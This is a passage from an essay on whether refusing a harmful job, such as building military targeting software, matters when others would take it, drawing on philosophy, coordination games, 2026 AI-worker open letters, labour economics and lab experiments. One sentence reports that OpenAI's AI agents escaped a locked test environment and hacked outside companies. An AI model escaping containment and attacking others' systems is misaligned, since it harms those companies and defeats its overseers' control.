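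Kagan's method gives each refusal an equal share of the effect of everyone refusing. If all 100 candidates refused, 10 posts would stay empty, so each refusal counts as a tenth of an empty post and prevents 1 unit of harm. With 12 candidates, each refusal counts as ten-twelfths of a post, or about 8 units. These are also the right expected values for someone who thinks every possible number of other refusals is equally likely.

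Ruth usually knows more than that, and Kagan considers such a case. He imagines a shopper who gets a phone call proving that exactly 66 other chickens will sell that day. A 67th can't complete a crate, so the consequentialist has no objection to buying it, leaving aside effects such as encouraging other people to eat chicken. A recruiter who tells Ruth about the forty other applications gives her much the same kind of information.

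Mark Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people normally have knowledge of this kind. He imagines a seller, Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would raise the next print run to 25,000 only if he sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows this can be practically certain that one more purchase won't trigger the larger run, so its expected effect is close to zero, far less than one extra T-shirt. Real supply chains have smaller buffers than Richard's, but Budolfson argues that the buffers' reliability matters more than their size. He says Kagan wrongly assumes that the chance of triggering a change in production is about 1 in n when better evidence is available.

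Spare applicants are a buffer too. The expected-value reply is very weak in Ruth's case if there are ninety of them and fairly strong if there are two, so it is strongest for scarce specialists and weakest for people with many rivals. Budolfson's objection doesn't excuse people with many rivals, however, because he directs it at consequentialists and leaves aside acts that violate someone's rights, such as joining a group assault that would have gone ahead anyway. Ruth's job may well be such an act if the strikes are wrongful killings.

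Nefsky's objection to Kagan is different. As Budolfson notes, she challenges his arguments for the claim that every case of collective harm must contain a point at which a single act makes a noticeable difference. On Kagan's view, if a thousand people each turn up a torture machine by one tiny step, and the victim reports no pain at step 0 but pain at step 1,000, his answer must change at some step. According to the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky is also sceptical of appeals to expected value, since they rely on either an extremely small chance or a very tiny difference. The dispute about thresholds matters less for hiring, where a post is either filled or empty, than for how much an extra engineer speeds up a project.

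Nefsky herself proposes that people can help without making a difference. In *Featured Philosop-her* (Nefsky 2016) she distinguishes causal contributions that make progress towards an outcome from those that are superfluous. She had illustrated the superfluous kind with a man called Small, who has the muscles of a two-year-old. His friends need to push a car uphill, and if he pushes too, the car will go no faster and their work will be no easier. Telling Small that pushing is his fair share of the work makes no sense, because his pushing doesn't do any of the work.

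Ruth's refusal could be like Small's pushing, or it could be one of the 91 that leave a post empty. Which it is depends on whether enough other people might refuse. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) rejects the idea that a merely imaginable group gives anyone a reason to act. If everyone in the city walked down my quiet street at once, people would die in the crush, but that gives me no reason to stay indoors. A refusal that nobody else will ever join is hard to defend as a way of helping, though it may still be right for the reasons of complicity discussed in the previous section.

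### How the belief makes itself true

According to the blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), someone surrounded by people who are certain to do the harm whatever she does has no reason to make futile attempts to cooperate with them, and the fault lies with the others. That seems fair if the others are villains, but it is harder to accept if they are conscientious people who each treat everyone else's choice as fixed.

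Suppose only two engineers, Ruth and Nadia, could build a system, and either could do it alone. The pay is worth 3 to each of them if both accept, and 5 to one who accepts alone, because a company short of staff has to offer more. (The next section looks at what refusals do to wages.) Both think the project is wrong, so if it goes ahead, each is worse off, whether or not she works on it. The table shows Ruth's results if that loss is 4 and if it is 6. Nadia's position is the same.

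| | Ruth minds by 4 | Ruth minds by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Ruth accepts, Nadia refuses | 1 | −1 |
| Ruth refuses, Nadia accepts | −4 | −6 |
| Both accept | −1 | −3 |

If they mind by 4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accepting, no matter what the other does, so both accept, although both would be happier if neither had. Telling Ruth that Nadia will refuse won't help, because Ruth still does better by accepting.

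If they mind by 6, Ruth wants to do whatever Nadia does, but refusing is better for her only if she thinks Nadia is more than 75% likely to refuse too. If both women put the chance at 50%, both accept. Each can then say she was right about the other, but the other accepted only because she had the same doubt. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and in such a game, finding out what the other person will do can solve the problem.

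Such beliefs can change quickly. Glover describes "spirals", in which people sell a currency because others are selling it, or vote for a small party because it is starting to look like it could win. A refusal can start a spiral if other candidates hear of it and begin to expect more refusals. If Ruth tells the recruiter that she has had a better offer, her refusal won't start one. Even if she says openly that the work is wrong, she will find it hard to know whether anyone will follow, and Glover concedes that people usually can't tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow.

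Parfit adds an obligation that applies rather well to Ruth. Someone who has done the best she could, given what everybody else was doing, may still not have done what she ought. She should also have asked whether she belonged to a group that could have done better together, and if she could have persuaded the group to do so, she ought to have.

### Pledges, unions and professional codes

Parfit's simplest remedy is a conditional agreement, in which each person promises to do her part only if everyone else promises the same. Nobody risks doing her part alone, and each has a reason to sign, since the agreement takes effect only if she does. It works only among people who can communicate and who trust one another, and unanimity is very hard to get in a large group. Parfit thinks many people dislike free-riding and would do their share without any formal agreement if they were sure that many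 others would too. But he points out that this dislike doesn't give them that assurance.

A pledge could instead bind once a set number of people had signed. To keep a post empty, that number must be large enough to leave fewer candidates than posts. Among 12 candidates for 10 posts, a pledge that binds at 3 signatures leaves one post empty if the other nine accept. Among 100 candidates, three people would give up jobs under the same pledge and achieve nothing, while a pledge that required 91 signatures might never take effect. If the company finds 5 more qualified engineers abroad after the 12 candidates have been counted and three have signed, leaving a post empty takes 8 refusals. The three signers have then given up the work for nothing, and anyone who hears about it will be slower to sign the next pledge. The pledge also depends on signers keeping their word when they are offered the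 job with a raise.

A union is better placed to hold people to a joint decision. It can support members who lose pay and bargain for a right to turn down military projects without being sacked. But it can withhold only its own members' labour, so a company that can hire outside the union can still replace them. Union members may also want the contract, because they join mostly to protect their jobs and might lose those jobs if the company loses business over a refusal.

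Professional codes are meant to settle which work people will refuse before anyone gets an offer. If all qualified people accept a rule against building certain weapons, Ruth has good reason to expect her rivals to refuse to build them. This works best where a profession controls who may practise. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose her licence, but nobody needs a licence to train an AI model. A code without penalties could still give Ruth some idea of what others will do, unless its wording is so broad that everyone can sign it and carry on as before.

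### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 Anthropic was refusing to let the War Department use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the department negotiated with Google and OpenAI. Staff at those two companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which described something very like an assurance game. The signers accused the department of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and said this would work only if "none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece 2026).

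Early on, The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 in total by 27 February, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits.

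The signers wanted their leaders to "stand together" in refusing the department's demands, as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They did not promise to refuse anything themselves. An executive would learn from the letter that several hundred employees disapproved, but not how many would leave or stop work if the company signed a contract anyway.

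OpenAI announced an agreement with the department hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, according to Hvylya's *Nearly 100 OpenAI employees back Anthropic's red lines*, which relayed a report in The Atlantic. Employees of rival companies then filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, signing in a personal capacity. Fortune reported that at least one OpenAI employee left over the dispute, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work. In May, Google and OpenAI were among eight companies that signed agreements with the department.

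The letter could have solved the problem only if both companies wanted to refuse and were held back by fear that the other would take the contract. If their leaders wanted the contract anyway, they were in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and a rival's refusal would have left more business for them. The letter also addressed only two companies, and six others signed agreements in May. Some of the six may not have had a comparable model to offer, but the department had more other possible suppliers than the letter accounted for.

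### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July, a second letter with more powerful signers made a more cautious request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' appeal mentioned earlier, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It cited a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

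It appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and had 1,324 by 2 August (Willison 2026). The signers included company leaders as well as staff, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Some of the signers could slow their own companies far more than any engineer could by resigning.

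The letter didn't commit its signers to slowing down, so they could keep making models more powerful without breaking any promise. It didn't even ask the government to impose a slower pace.

The statement may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. If Pachocki and Amodei would each slow down provided the other did, each gains from learning this about the other. But a signature on a request for tools is weak evidence of how either would behave when a rival was about to release a better model. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which would be true in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance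 game, companies mainly need a way to check that the others have slowed down, while in a prisoner's dilemma they also need someone to penalise those who don't.

OpenAI responded that frontier AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. So a frontier AI company can pause briefly without waiting for its rivals, at least when the danger is its own security failure.

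Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved. Their employees could have started too, by pledging to stop capabilities work once an agreed share of the technical staff at every leading company had signed the pledge. That would have been a much bigger commitment than this letter, and some of its 1,324 signatories would surely not have made it.

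## How one refusal affects wages and hiring

Most refusals are private, but they can still affect wages and hiring. An employer that loses a candidate may hire someone else, who is then unavailable to other employers. It can also raise the pay, wait a few months or manage with a smaller team. People who say that someone else will do the work usually assume that one person replaces another and everything else stays the same.

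### The replacement's old job

In his 2012 thesis on this problem, Benjamin Todd started from what he called the simple analysis, which says that the consequences of taking a job are the difference between what you would do in it and what your replacement would do. He rejected this analysis because it ignores the rest of the chain of replacements. His refined analysis adds up the differences at every link in the chain.

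Suppose Ruth turns down the targeting post and goes to work on maps. Tomas, who was writing scheduling software for a hospital supplier, takes the post instead. The supplier replaces him with Mina, who leaves a mobile games company that doesn't replace her. The simple analysis counts only the difference between the targeting system Ruth would have built and the one Tomas builds. The refined analysis also counts Ruth's maps, the games that nobody makes, and any difference between Tomas's hospital software and Mina's. The losses in this chain look small, but if the hospital supplier had failed to replace Tomas, Ruth's refusal would have harmed patients.

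Economists call such a sequence a vacancy chain. It ends when a post goes to someone who was unemployed, or whose old firm was shrinking and didn't want to refill the job. These chains are very common. In *Vacancy Chains*, Elsby, Gottfries and colleagues (2025) studied US workplaces that often report the same number of staff for years while people leave and join. The Philadelphia Fed's *The propagation of vacancy chains and their impact on labor market dynamics* reports their estimate that replacing people who had left accounted for 45% of all hiring. Schoefer and Mercan report in *Jobs and Matches* that employers class 56% of their vacancies as replacements for people who quit.

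Firms refill posts because creating a position, or restarting an idle one, costs much more than replacing someone who leaves. This suggests that if Ruth quits an established team, the company has a strong reason to replace her, since it has already paid to create her post. If she declines to be the first engineer on a new project, the company has spent less and can more easily drop the plan. The hiring figures measure only headcount, so they don't show that Tomas would be as good at the job as Ruth.

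Todd thought that the job-related consequences, traced along the chain, would usually settle which career an ethically minded person should choose. He considered the objections that some acts are wrong whatever their results and that taking a bad job sends a harmful signal, and concluded that the consequences often outweigh both. Even among people who agree with him, hardly anyone can follow the chain past the first link or two. For example, Ruth might find out that Tomas is the next candidate, but she won't find out about Mina.

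### What 80,000 Hours withdrew

The early posts on the 80,000 Hours website mostly used the simple analysis. *The replaceability effect*, on working in unethical industries, considered what happens when someone decides not to become a banker. It answered, "Someone else gets the job", and added that a reader who worries about ethics would probably behave better in the job than the replacement. *Just what is making a difference* applied the same reasoning to ethical careers. It argued that these careers are so competitive that the runner-up will be nearly as good as the winner, and that most people who enter one make a difference of "almost zero". A note at the top of that post now says it is out of date.

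In the 2015 post that withdrew much of this, 80,000 Hours described two ways people had misused the argument. Some took a potentially harmful job, perhaps to donate the pay or build skills, and ignored the harm because someone else would have done it. Others were considering a job at an effective charity and ignored the good they would do there, for the same reason. The argument shows only that a person's real impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. If it is half as large, then "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm".

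The post also gave reasons against harmful jobs that don't depend on who else would take them, such as the damage to one's character and reputation and the encouragement to others. But Todd mainly regretted that 80,000 Hours might have put some people off good jobs where they were needed, including jobs at 80,000 Hours itself. Wrongly taking a job like Ruth's seems worse than wrongly staying away from a charity, because it may mean helping to kill people rather than just failing to help.

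### Christiano's steps

Paul Christiano, now best known for his work on AI safety, tried to replace the simple analysis with an economic one. *Replaceability* (Christiano, 2013) gives a series of answers to what difference taking a job makes, each meant to be less naive than the one before.

Someone who joins a field adds slightly to the supply of workers, which lowers pay slightly, and employers then pay for a little more work. People who have just discovered replaceability overlook this effect when they conclude that their work doesn't matter and that only their salary does, since they can spend it differently from their replacements. Christiano thought the effect was small in most industries, because when pay drops, other workers leave for better-paid jobs elsewhere. Those workers then lower pay in the fields they enter, and the chain of effects becomes impossible to follow.

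Christiano proposed to stop following it. If the labour market uses people roughly where they are most productive, an extra worker adds one person's work to the economy, and it hardly matters which job she takes. Ruth's refusal would then barely change the amount of targeting software in the world. But Christiano noticed that this leaves out people's values. Workers don't choose jobs for money alone, and a person who turns one down on moral grounds slightly changes what work the workforce is willing to do and at what wages, and so which work gets done. He said he didn't know whether the later steps of his argument were reasonable, and hoped that someone who knew more economics would take up the question.

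MacAskill and Todd asked Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan to answer a narrower version of the replaceability question: if one more person joins a type of work, how many more jobs of that type will exist, on average? The resulting article, 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), gives an answer somewhere between zero and one, depending on two numbers.

### Deriving the replacement rate

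The elasticity of labour supply, ε, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises when pay goes up by 1%. If ε is 2, a 1% raise attracts 2% more people. The size of the elasticity of labour demand, η, is the percentage by which employers reduce the number of workers they want when pay goes up by 1%. If η is 0.5, they want 0.5% fewer workers after a 1% raise.

Suppose L people work in Ruth's field, and Ruth withdraws from it. At the old pay, employers still want L workers but can find only L − 1. They compete for the people who are left, and pay rises by some small fraction x. The higher pay brings in ε × x × L workers from elsewhere, and it also persuades employers to do without η × x × L workers. Pay stops rising once these two responses together close the gap of one:

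εxL + ηxL = 1, so x = 1 / (L(ε + η))

The workers who come in make up the replacement rate, r, and the jobs that employers do without are the fall in total employment:

r = εxL = ε / (ε + η)

Fall in employment = ηxL = η / (ε + η) = 1 − r

The total response to one refusal doesn't depend on the size of the field, because in a bigger field the refusal changes pay by less but more people are there to respond to the change.

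With ε = 2 and η = 0.5, the replacement rate is 2/2.5, or 0.8. Other people supply four-fifths of the labour Ruth withdraws, so the field shrinks by a fifth of a worker. If the field has 10,000 engineers who earn $200,000 each, each engineer's pay rises by 0.004%, or $8 a year.

The fifth of an engineer is an average over many refusals. No manager revises a budget over $8, and most refusals change nothing, but a few cause an employer to give up on a post. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan gives the example of a newcomer who pushes the hourly wage in a field down from $15.01 to $15.00. If there is a 50% chance that this leads some employer to hire one more person, the expected increase is half a job. Even if firms ignore such small changes, a thousand newcomers together may have an effect, and each then accounts on average for a thousandth of it.

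This reasoning about wages is the same as Kagan's about chickens, and Budolfson's objection applies to both. If Ruth knows that her employer has money to spare and forty applicants, the average effect of a refusal is the wrong estimate of the effect of hers. But the average is a reasonable guide in a field with many employers, where she usually doesn't know which of them would cancel an opening after one more refusal.

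### What makes workers easy to replace

If the two elasticities are equal, the replacement rate is one half. It is higher where workers respond to pay more than employers do. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan says this is the case in banking and consultancy, because people there have skills they can use in many other industries, so they move in and out easily as pay changes. The rate is likely to be lower in charity work, because people who want to work for a charity tend to want it whatever the pay, and a small raise attracts few others.

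Ruth's replacement rate, r, depends on how many engineers are close enough to indifferent that slightly better pay would make them switch, rather than directly on how many approve of targeting software. Strong feelings for or against the job both lower r, because people who have them are unlikely to switch for a small raise. If half the profession would refuse at any salary and the other half is already doing the work, a raise attracts almost nobody, and r is low. But r is high if thousands of people have mild qualms that another $5,000 would overcome, even though most of them would report reservations in a survey.

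The replacement rate, r, depends just as much on employers. A company with a rich contract and a deadline will pay whatever wage it needs to fill the job, so its elasticity of demand for labour, η, is close to zero and r is close to 1. If the work barely pays for itself, a small rise in labour costs may end it. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan suspects that demand is fairly inelastic wherever a business runs mainly on its employees' knowledge, because it has few substitutes for them. That would make engineers more replaceable than one might think, though the same specialised knowledge can also make supply inelastic, which lowers r.

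Good estimates for a particular occupation are rare, and the ones that exist can disagree wildly. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites one study that put the elasticity of nurses' supply to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one that put it at 0.1. With η at 0.5, the older figures give a replacement rate of between 72% and 88%, and the newer one gives 17%. (The next sections but one look at more direct evidence on replacement and on the extra pay that employers offer for unpopular work.)

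Todd has offered guesses instead. In a comment on a blog post by Ben Kuhn, he said that one more person who wants a job creates between 0.2 and 0.8 of an extra job, which means a replacement rate of between 20% and 80%. In a podcast conversation, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues 2020), he guessed that the average was about 0.5. Arden Koehler said that this sounded "suspiciously convenient". Someone who knew nothing about how workers and employers respond might naturally assume that they respond equally, which also gives 0.5.

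### From lost workers to harm

Suppose Ruth would do 100 units of harm in the post and a full-time replacement would do h′. With a replacement rate of 0.8, refusing leads on average to 0.8h′ units of harm, so by taking the job she adds

100 − 0.8h′

If the replacement would do as much harm as Ruth, she adds 20 units of harm. She adds none if h′ is 125, and she prevents harm only if h′ is higher. In general, the strong version of the argument works only if the replacement is at least 1/r times as harmful as she is. This is a quarter more harmful at r = 0.8 and twice as harmful at r = 0.5.

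The formula still leaves out the other jobs. Call the good that Ruth would do elsewhere if she refused *a*, and the good lost when a replacement leaves an old job to take hers *b*. Both figures should allow for whoever else would fill those other jobs. Taking the post then makes the world worse by

100 − 0.8h′ + a − 0.8b

| Harm a replacement would do (h′) | Good Ruth would do elsewhere (a) | Good lost from the replacement's old job (b) | Effect of Ruth accepting |
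|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 units worse |
| 125 | 0 | 0 | no difference |
| 125 | 20 | 0 | 20 units worse |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 20 units better |
| 100 | 0 | −100 | 100 units worse |

In the fourth row, Ruth and Tomas are equally careful engineers and would do the same harm in the targeting job, but Tomas's hospital software is valuable and his employer would struggle to replace him. Ruth therefore does more good by taking the targeting job and leaving him where he is. This is an odd reason for building weapons, though people accept the same reasoning about good jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* says that it can be worth taking a role in which you are no better than your replacement, because that frees them to do something else. Ruth could use this defence only if she had some idea who would take the job if she refused, and had no similarly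 valuable work of her own to go to.

In the last row, the replacement comes from a rival that builds an equally harmful targeting system and doesn't refill the post they left. Ruth's refusal has then stopped 100 units of harm, even though the company she turned down replaced her easily. A company that is one of many competing for the same engineers can always get another by paying the going rate, so its own replacement rate is close to 1. The industry as a whole can't do this because it has to attract people from outside, so its rate is lower. Ruth should use the company's rate if she objects to one company's contract, and the industry's if she thinks the whole industry is doing harm.

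If everyone in the chain ends up with a job somewhere, Ruth's refusal moves a fifth of an engineer from targeting systems to the rest of the economy. The rest of the economy gains one engineer when she goes to work elsewhere, and loses 0.8 of one to her old field. Christiano thought r was nearly 1 in most industries, and if it were exactly 1, her refusal would move nobody.

### Fixed posts and fixed pay

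The calculation assumes that pay can change and that employers can hire more or fewer people. In some fields, those assumptions are wrong. Britain trains a roughly fixed number of barristers each year and has far more applicants than places, so when one applicant withdraws, the number of barristers stays the same. Similarly, if Ruth's company has a contract that specifies thirty engineers, and plenty of qualified people want the work, an engineer who refuses the job will simply be replaced by another.

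Pay that stays above the market level has a similar effect. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's example is Asian garment factories where a minimum wage leaves more people wanting jobs than there are jobs. If one worker refuses a job there, someone else who wants it takes it. But if the employer has fixed pay below the market level, nobody is waiting for the job, and the same refusal leaves a post empty. A government laboratory on a civil service pay scale could be in either position, depending on what private companies offer that year.

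The effect of a refusal also depends on the stage of a person's career. Medical schools have a limited number of places, so a student who gives one up doesn't change how many doctors there will be. A doctor who gives up medicine after qualifying probably does reduce the number, since hospitals can't quickly train another. Similarly, an AI company with a fixed intake of graduates may need only a day to replace one who declines an offer, but find it far harder to replace one who joins and quits five years later.

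### Rare skills and slow hiring

The market calculation also treats workers as interchangeable, which is roughly true in some jobs but clearly false in others. On the podcast, Todd said that the top candidate for a job could plausibly have twice the impact of the marginal one. If Ruth would do 100 units of harm, her replacement would do 50, and r is 0.8, she adds 60 units by accepting the job.

A larger applicant pool doesn't necessarily make this gap smaller. Whether it does depends on how ability varies among the applicants, according to 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019). If ability follows a bell curve, the best two applicants tend to be closer together in a bigger pool. If a few people are many times as productive as the rest, a bigger pool is more likely to contain one of them, and the gap between first and second tends to grow. So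 Ruth can't infer from forty applications that the runner-up would be nearly as good. 80,000 Hours made that inference about competitive careers in its early posts.

A less skilled replacement may also be worth less to an employer than the difference in skill suggests. In some rough notes on career choice, Christiano (2013) pointed out that every employee uses up managers' time, training and coordination, so a person who gets two-thirds as much done is worth much less than two-thirds as much, and an employer might not want to hire them at all. He also thought that people who care about a project work harder in ways that no manager can check. He was writing about good causes, but a zealot in a weapons laboratory has the same advantage. This is a problem for Ruth if she is relying on her reluctance to make her less harmful, because she may not be all that reluctant if she works well enough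 to keep the job.

Finding a replacement also takes time. The supply of workers is less elastic in the short run because people choose a field when they take a degree and can't switch as soon as pay rises. Suppose nobody replaces Ruth for a year, and after that the replacement rate is the usual 0.8. The average rate over a five-year project is then 0.64, so if her replacement would be equally harmful, she adds 36 units rather than 20 by accepting the job. In *A Model of Worker Deaths and Firm Adjustment*, Lazarus (2022) estimated from German firms' reactions to employees' deaths that replacing a worker costs about two years' salary. Some firms will delay hiring a replacement or decide they don't need one.

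### When staff are not the bottleneck

Harm comes from what a company produces, and the number of people it employs is only a rough guide to that. When someone leaves, the company can ask the remaining staff to work longer hours or automate some of the work. Headcount then falls and the replacement rate looks low, even if the company still delivers its product, such as a targeting system, on schedule.

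A company that trains AI models needs computing power as well as engineers. If everyone on Ruth's team is already waiting for time on the same chips, another engineer mostly makes the queue longer. Todd made the equivalent point about medicine, where the effect of an extra doctor depends on how much hospitals are held back by a shortage of doctors rather than of nurses or equipment. He also warned that an extra doctor will achieve much less than the average doctor, because a country's existing doctors already treat the most urgent cases.

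Ruth's 100 units should therefore be the harm that one more engineer adds, not the whole project's harm divided by the number of people on it. Suppose she got 100 by dividing, and that with chips in short supply a 1% larger team gets only 0.3% more done. Her figure should then have been 30. With an equally productive replacement and r at 0.8, she adds 6 units by taking the job, not 20. This strengthens the case for taking it, but only for someone who does an ordinary share of the work. An engineer who finds a way to train the same model on half the chips removes the bottleneck, so her figure should be raised instead of lowered.

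### Firms that hire everyone good enough

Some employers hire as many qualified people as they can find. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that was doing this when he wrote. (He didn't think its work was unethical.) Someone who joins such a firm doesn't take anyone's place, so if she refuses, it has one fewer employee. Here η is infinite and r is zero, so an engineer who takes a harmful job there is responsible for the full 100 units, however bad the other applicants are. Kuhn thought this sort of hiring might be especially common among the firms best suited to people who take well-paid jobs in order to donate. His experience in software and finance fitted that, though he admitted it was anecdotal.

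Christiano replied in the comments that the firm must have set its hiring bar somehow. A business that hires anyone who will earn it more than they cost will seem to insiders to have a fixed bar and no limit on numbers. But how much a new trader can earn for the firm depends on how many traders the whole sector has. If people leave finance, an additional trader becomes more valuable, so firms lower the bar and hire someone they would have rejected. He expected the final result to be much closer to the ordinary supply-and-demand answer than to Kuhn's.

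They may both be right, over different periods. On the podcast, Todd described a start-up that has 50 employees and could eventually use a thousand. For years, the only limit on its growth is how fast its managers can find and train good people, so each one who declines leaves it a person short. Eventually it reaches its full size and the usual calculation applies, but by then most of the people who were deciding whether to join will have moved on. If Ruth fears harm from a system due next spring, changes in the hiring bar over the next ten years matter little to her decision.

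She can at least find out which kind of firm she is dealing with by asking what it would do if it couldn't hire her, as 80,000 Hours suggested in its 2015 post. If the recruiter says the job would go to the next person on the list, the replacement rate for that job is close to 1. If he says they would have to keep looking, it is close to zero until they find someone. He also wants her to accept, so he may well tell her that there is nobody else like her, without realising that being hard to replace is her best reason to refuse.

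## Experiments on the excuse that someone else would do it

Ruth thinks someone else would take the job if she refused it. Whether or not she is right, that belief may make her more willing to take it. Economists have tested whether such beliefs have this effect in laboratory experiments. They use the term "replacement excuse" for justifying a selfish act by saying that someone else would have done it. In a typical experiment, people can take a small sum of money, but doing so causes some harm, such as the loss of a donation to charity. The researchers then compare people who could prevent the harm by refusing with people who probably couldn't.

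### Mice and markets

Much of this research goes back to *Morals and Markets* (2013), in which Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn €10 to let a healthy young mouse die by gassing. Of those who decided alone, 45.9% took the money. Other participants bargained in pairs, one as buyer and one as seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In these pairs, 72.2% of sellers accepted €10 or less, as did 75.9% in a larger market with several buyers and sellers.

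The paired version can't show that the traders told themselves someone else would do it, because nobody could take the place of a seller who walked away, and the mouse was saved. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) point out in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* that the excuse has limited scope even in a larger market if each person may trade only once, because at least one person in every pair that trades is pivotal. If sellers outnumber buyers, for example, a spare seller can replace one who refuses, but nobody can replace a buyer who does.

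The comparison also had a simpler flaw. People who decided alone did so once, while the pairs bargained for ten rounds, and a seller who accepted €10 or less in any round counted as willing to kill. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two differences. Students in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs, or leave the money and have the researchers give 60 francs to a charity that pays for surgery on leprosy patients in India. Some bargained in pairs and others decided without bargaining, and in each case some did it once and others ten times. These are the shares who would give up the surgery for 10 francs or less:

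| | Once | Ten times |
|---|---|---|
| No bargaining | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in pairs | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The difference between the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table almost exactly matches the 2013 result. But bargaining made no significant difference when people made the same number of decisions.

Repetition raised the figures partly because one selfish choice in ten rounds was enough to count. Of the 98 people who decided ten times without bargaining, 41 gave the same answer every time, and they were no more selfish than people who decided once. Nearly all of the other 57, whose answers varied, chose 10 francs or less at least once, but fewer than half did so in every round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may have felt a generous choice in one round permitted a selfish one in another. Ruth's job would resemble the repeated version, since she would face a new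 decision with every task her manager assigned. An engineer with fairly firm principles might still give way on a few of those tasks.

Ziegler and colleagues later did find a gap between people who had made equally many decisions. Over four rounds, 59% of those deciding alone gave up a €1.50 donation for €1.50 or less at least once, compared with 89% in a market where each person could trade one unit per round. In the first round the gap was much smaller and only weakly significant. So economists still disagree about whether markets in themselves make people behave worse. Answering Ruth's narrower question requires an experiment in which some people can be sure that their refusal will change the outcome and others can't.

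### One vote out of eight

For an experiment in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) put 128 people into groups of eight and made each group responsible for eight mice. Everyone chose privately between €10 and nothing. If even one member took the money, all eight mice died, and the members who had refused still got nothing.

In these groups 58.6% took the money, against 46.0% of 124 people who each decided the fate of a single mouse. (This sample size and percentage match the 2013 experiment, so the two papers probably share this comparison group.) The difference is about 13 percentage points and only just statistically significant. It may understate the effect, because a group member whose choice decided the outcome would be killing eight mice rather than one.

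Every mouse in all sixteen groups died, mostly because one yes among a group's eight members was enough to kill its mice. If the group members had behaved exactly like the people deciding alone, 54% of whom refused, the chance of all eight refusing would have been 0.54⁸, or less than 1%. Nearly all the mice would have died anyway, so the deaths are weak evidence that the excuse made people more willing to kill. A company with one post and eight qualified candidates is in a similar position, because it needs only one of them to accept.

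The mice were left over from animal research, and the laboratory would have gassed them all if the economists hadn't intervened. Participants learned this only afterwards. When they chose, they thought a mouse they spared would live out its lifespan of about two years, and the spared mice did.

More informative than the death toll is what people expected of one another. Falk and colleagues asked each group member how likely it was that all seven others had refused, which is the chance of being pivotal. Call this chance p. Let the €10 be worth 1 to the participant, and let c be how much she minds the deaths of the eight mice, in the same units. If she takes the money, the mice certainly die and she ends up with 1 − c. If she refuses, they die only if somebody else takes it, so she expects −(1 − p)c. Taking the money is at least as good for her when

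1 − c ≥ −(1 − p)c, which simplifies to c ≤ 1/p.

Someone sure of being pivotal will take the money only if she minds the deaths no more than losing €10, while someone who puts the chance at 10% will take it even if she minds them as much as losing €100. The choices broadly followed this pattern, since people who thought themselves less likely to be pivotal were much more likely to take the money. Fitting the model to the data, the economists estimated that the average participant minded the deaths as much as losing about €71, and that about 14% refuse on principle, whatever they expect others to do.

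These estimates assume that how much people care about mice is unrelated to what they expect of others. That is doubtful, because someone who cares little may well assume that others care little too, and would kill the mice with or without the excuse. A second experiment reduces this concern. Participants chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer, and in groups of eight, one selfish choice destroyed the group's whole €120 donation. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% took the money, compared with 58.3% in groups. When the researchers unexpectedly repeated the choice, the share taking the money barely changed among people deciding alone but rose to about 71% in groups, whose members had just learned that their donation was gone. After allowing for first-round choices, the participants whose estimate of being pivotal fell the most between rounds were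 the most likely to take the money in the second, which a fixed indifference to charity wouldn't explain.

Participants thought they had far more influence than they did, so they were not fooling themselves into feeling powerless. Given how often people actually refused, the chance that all seven others would refuse was about 0.2%, and almost everyone guessed higher. Outsiders who had no money to gain from the excuse made similar guesses. If participants had known the true odds, more of them would probably have taken the money.

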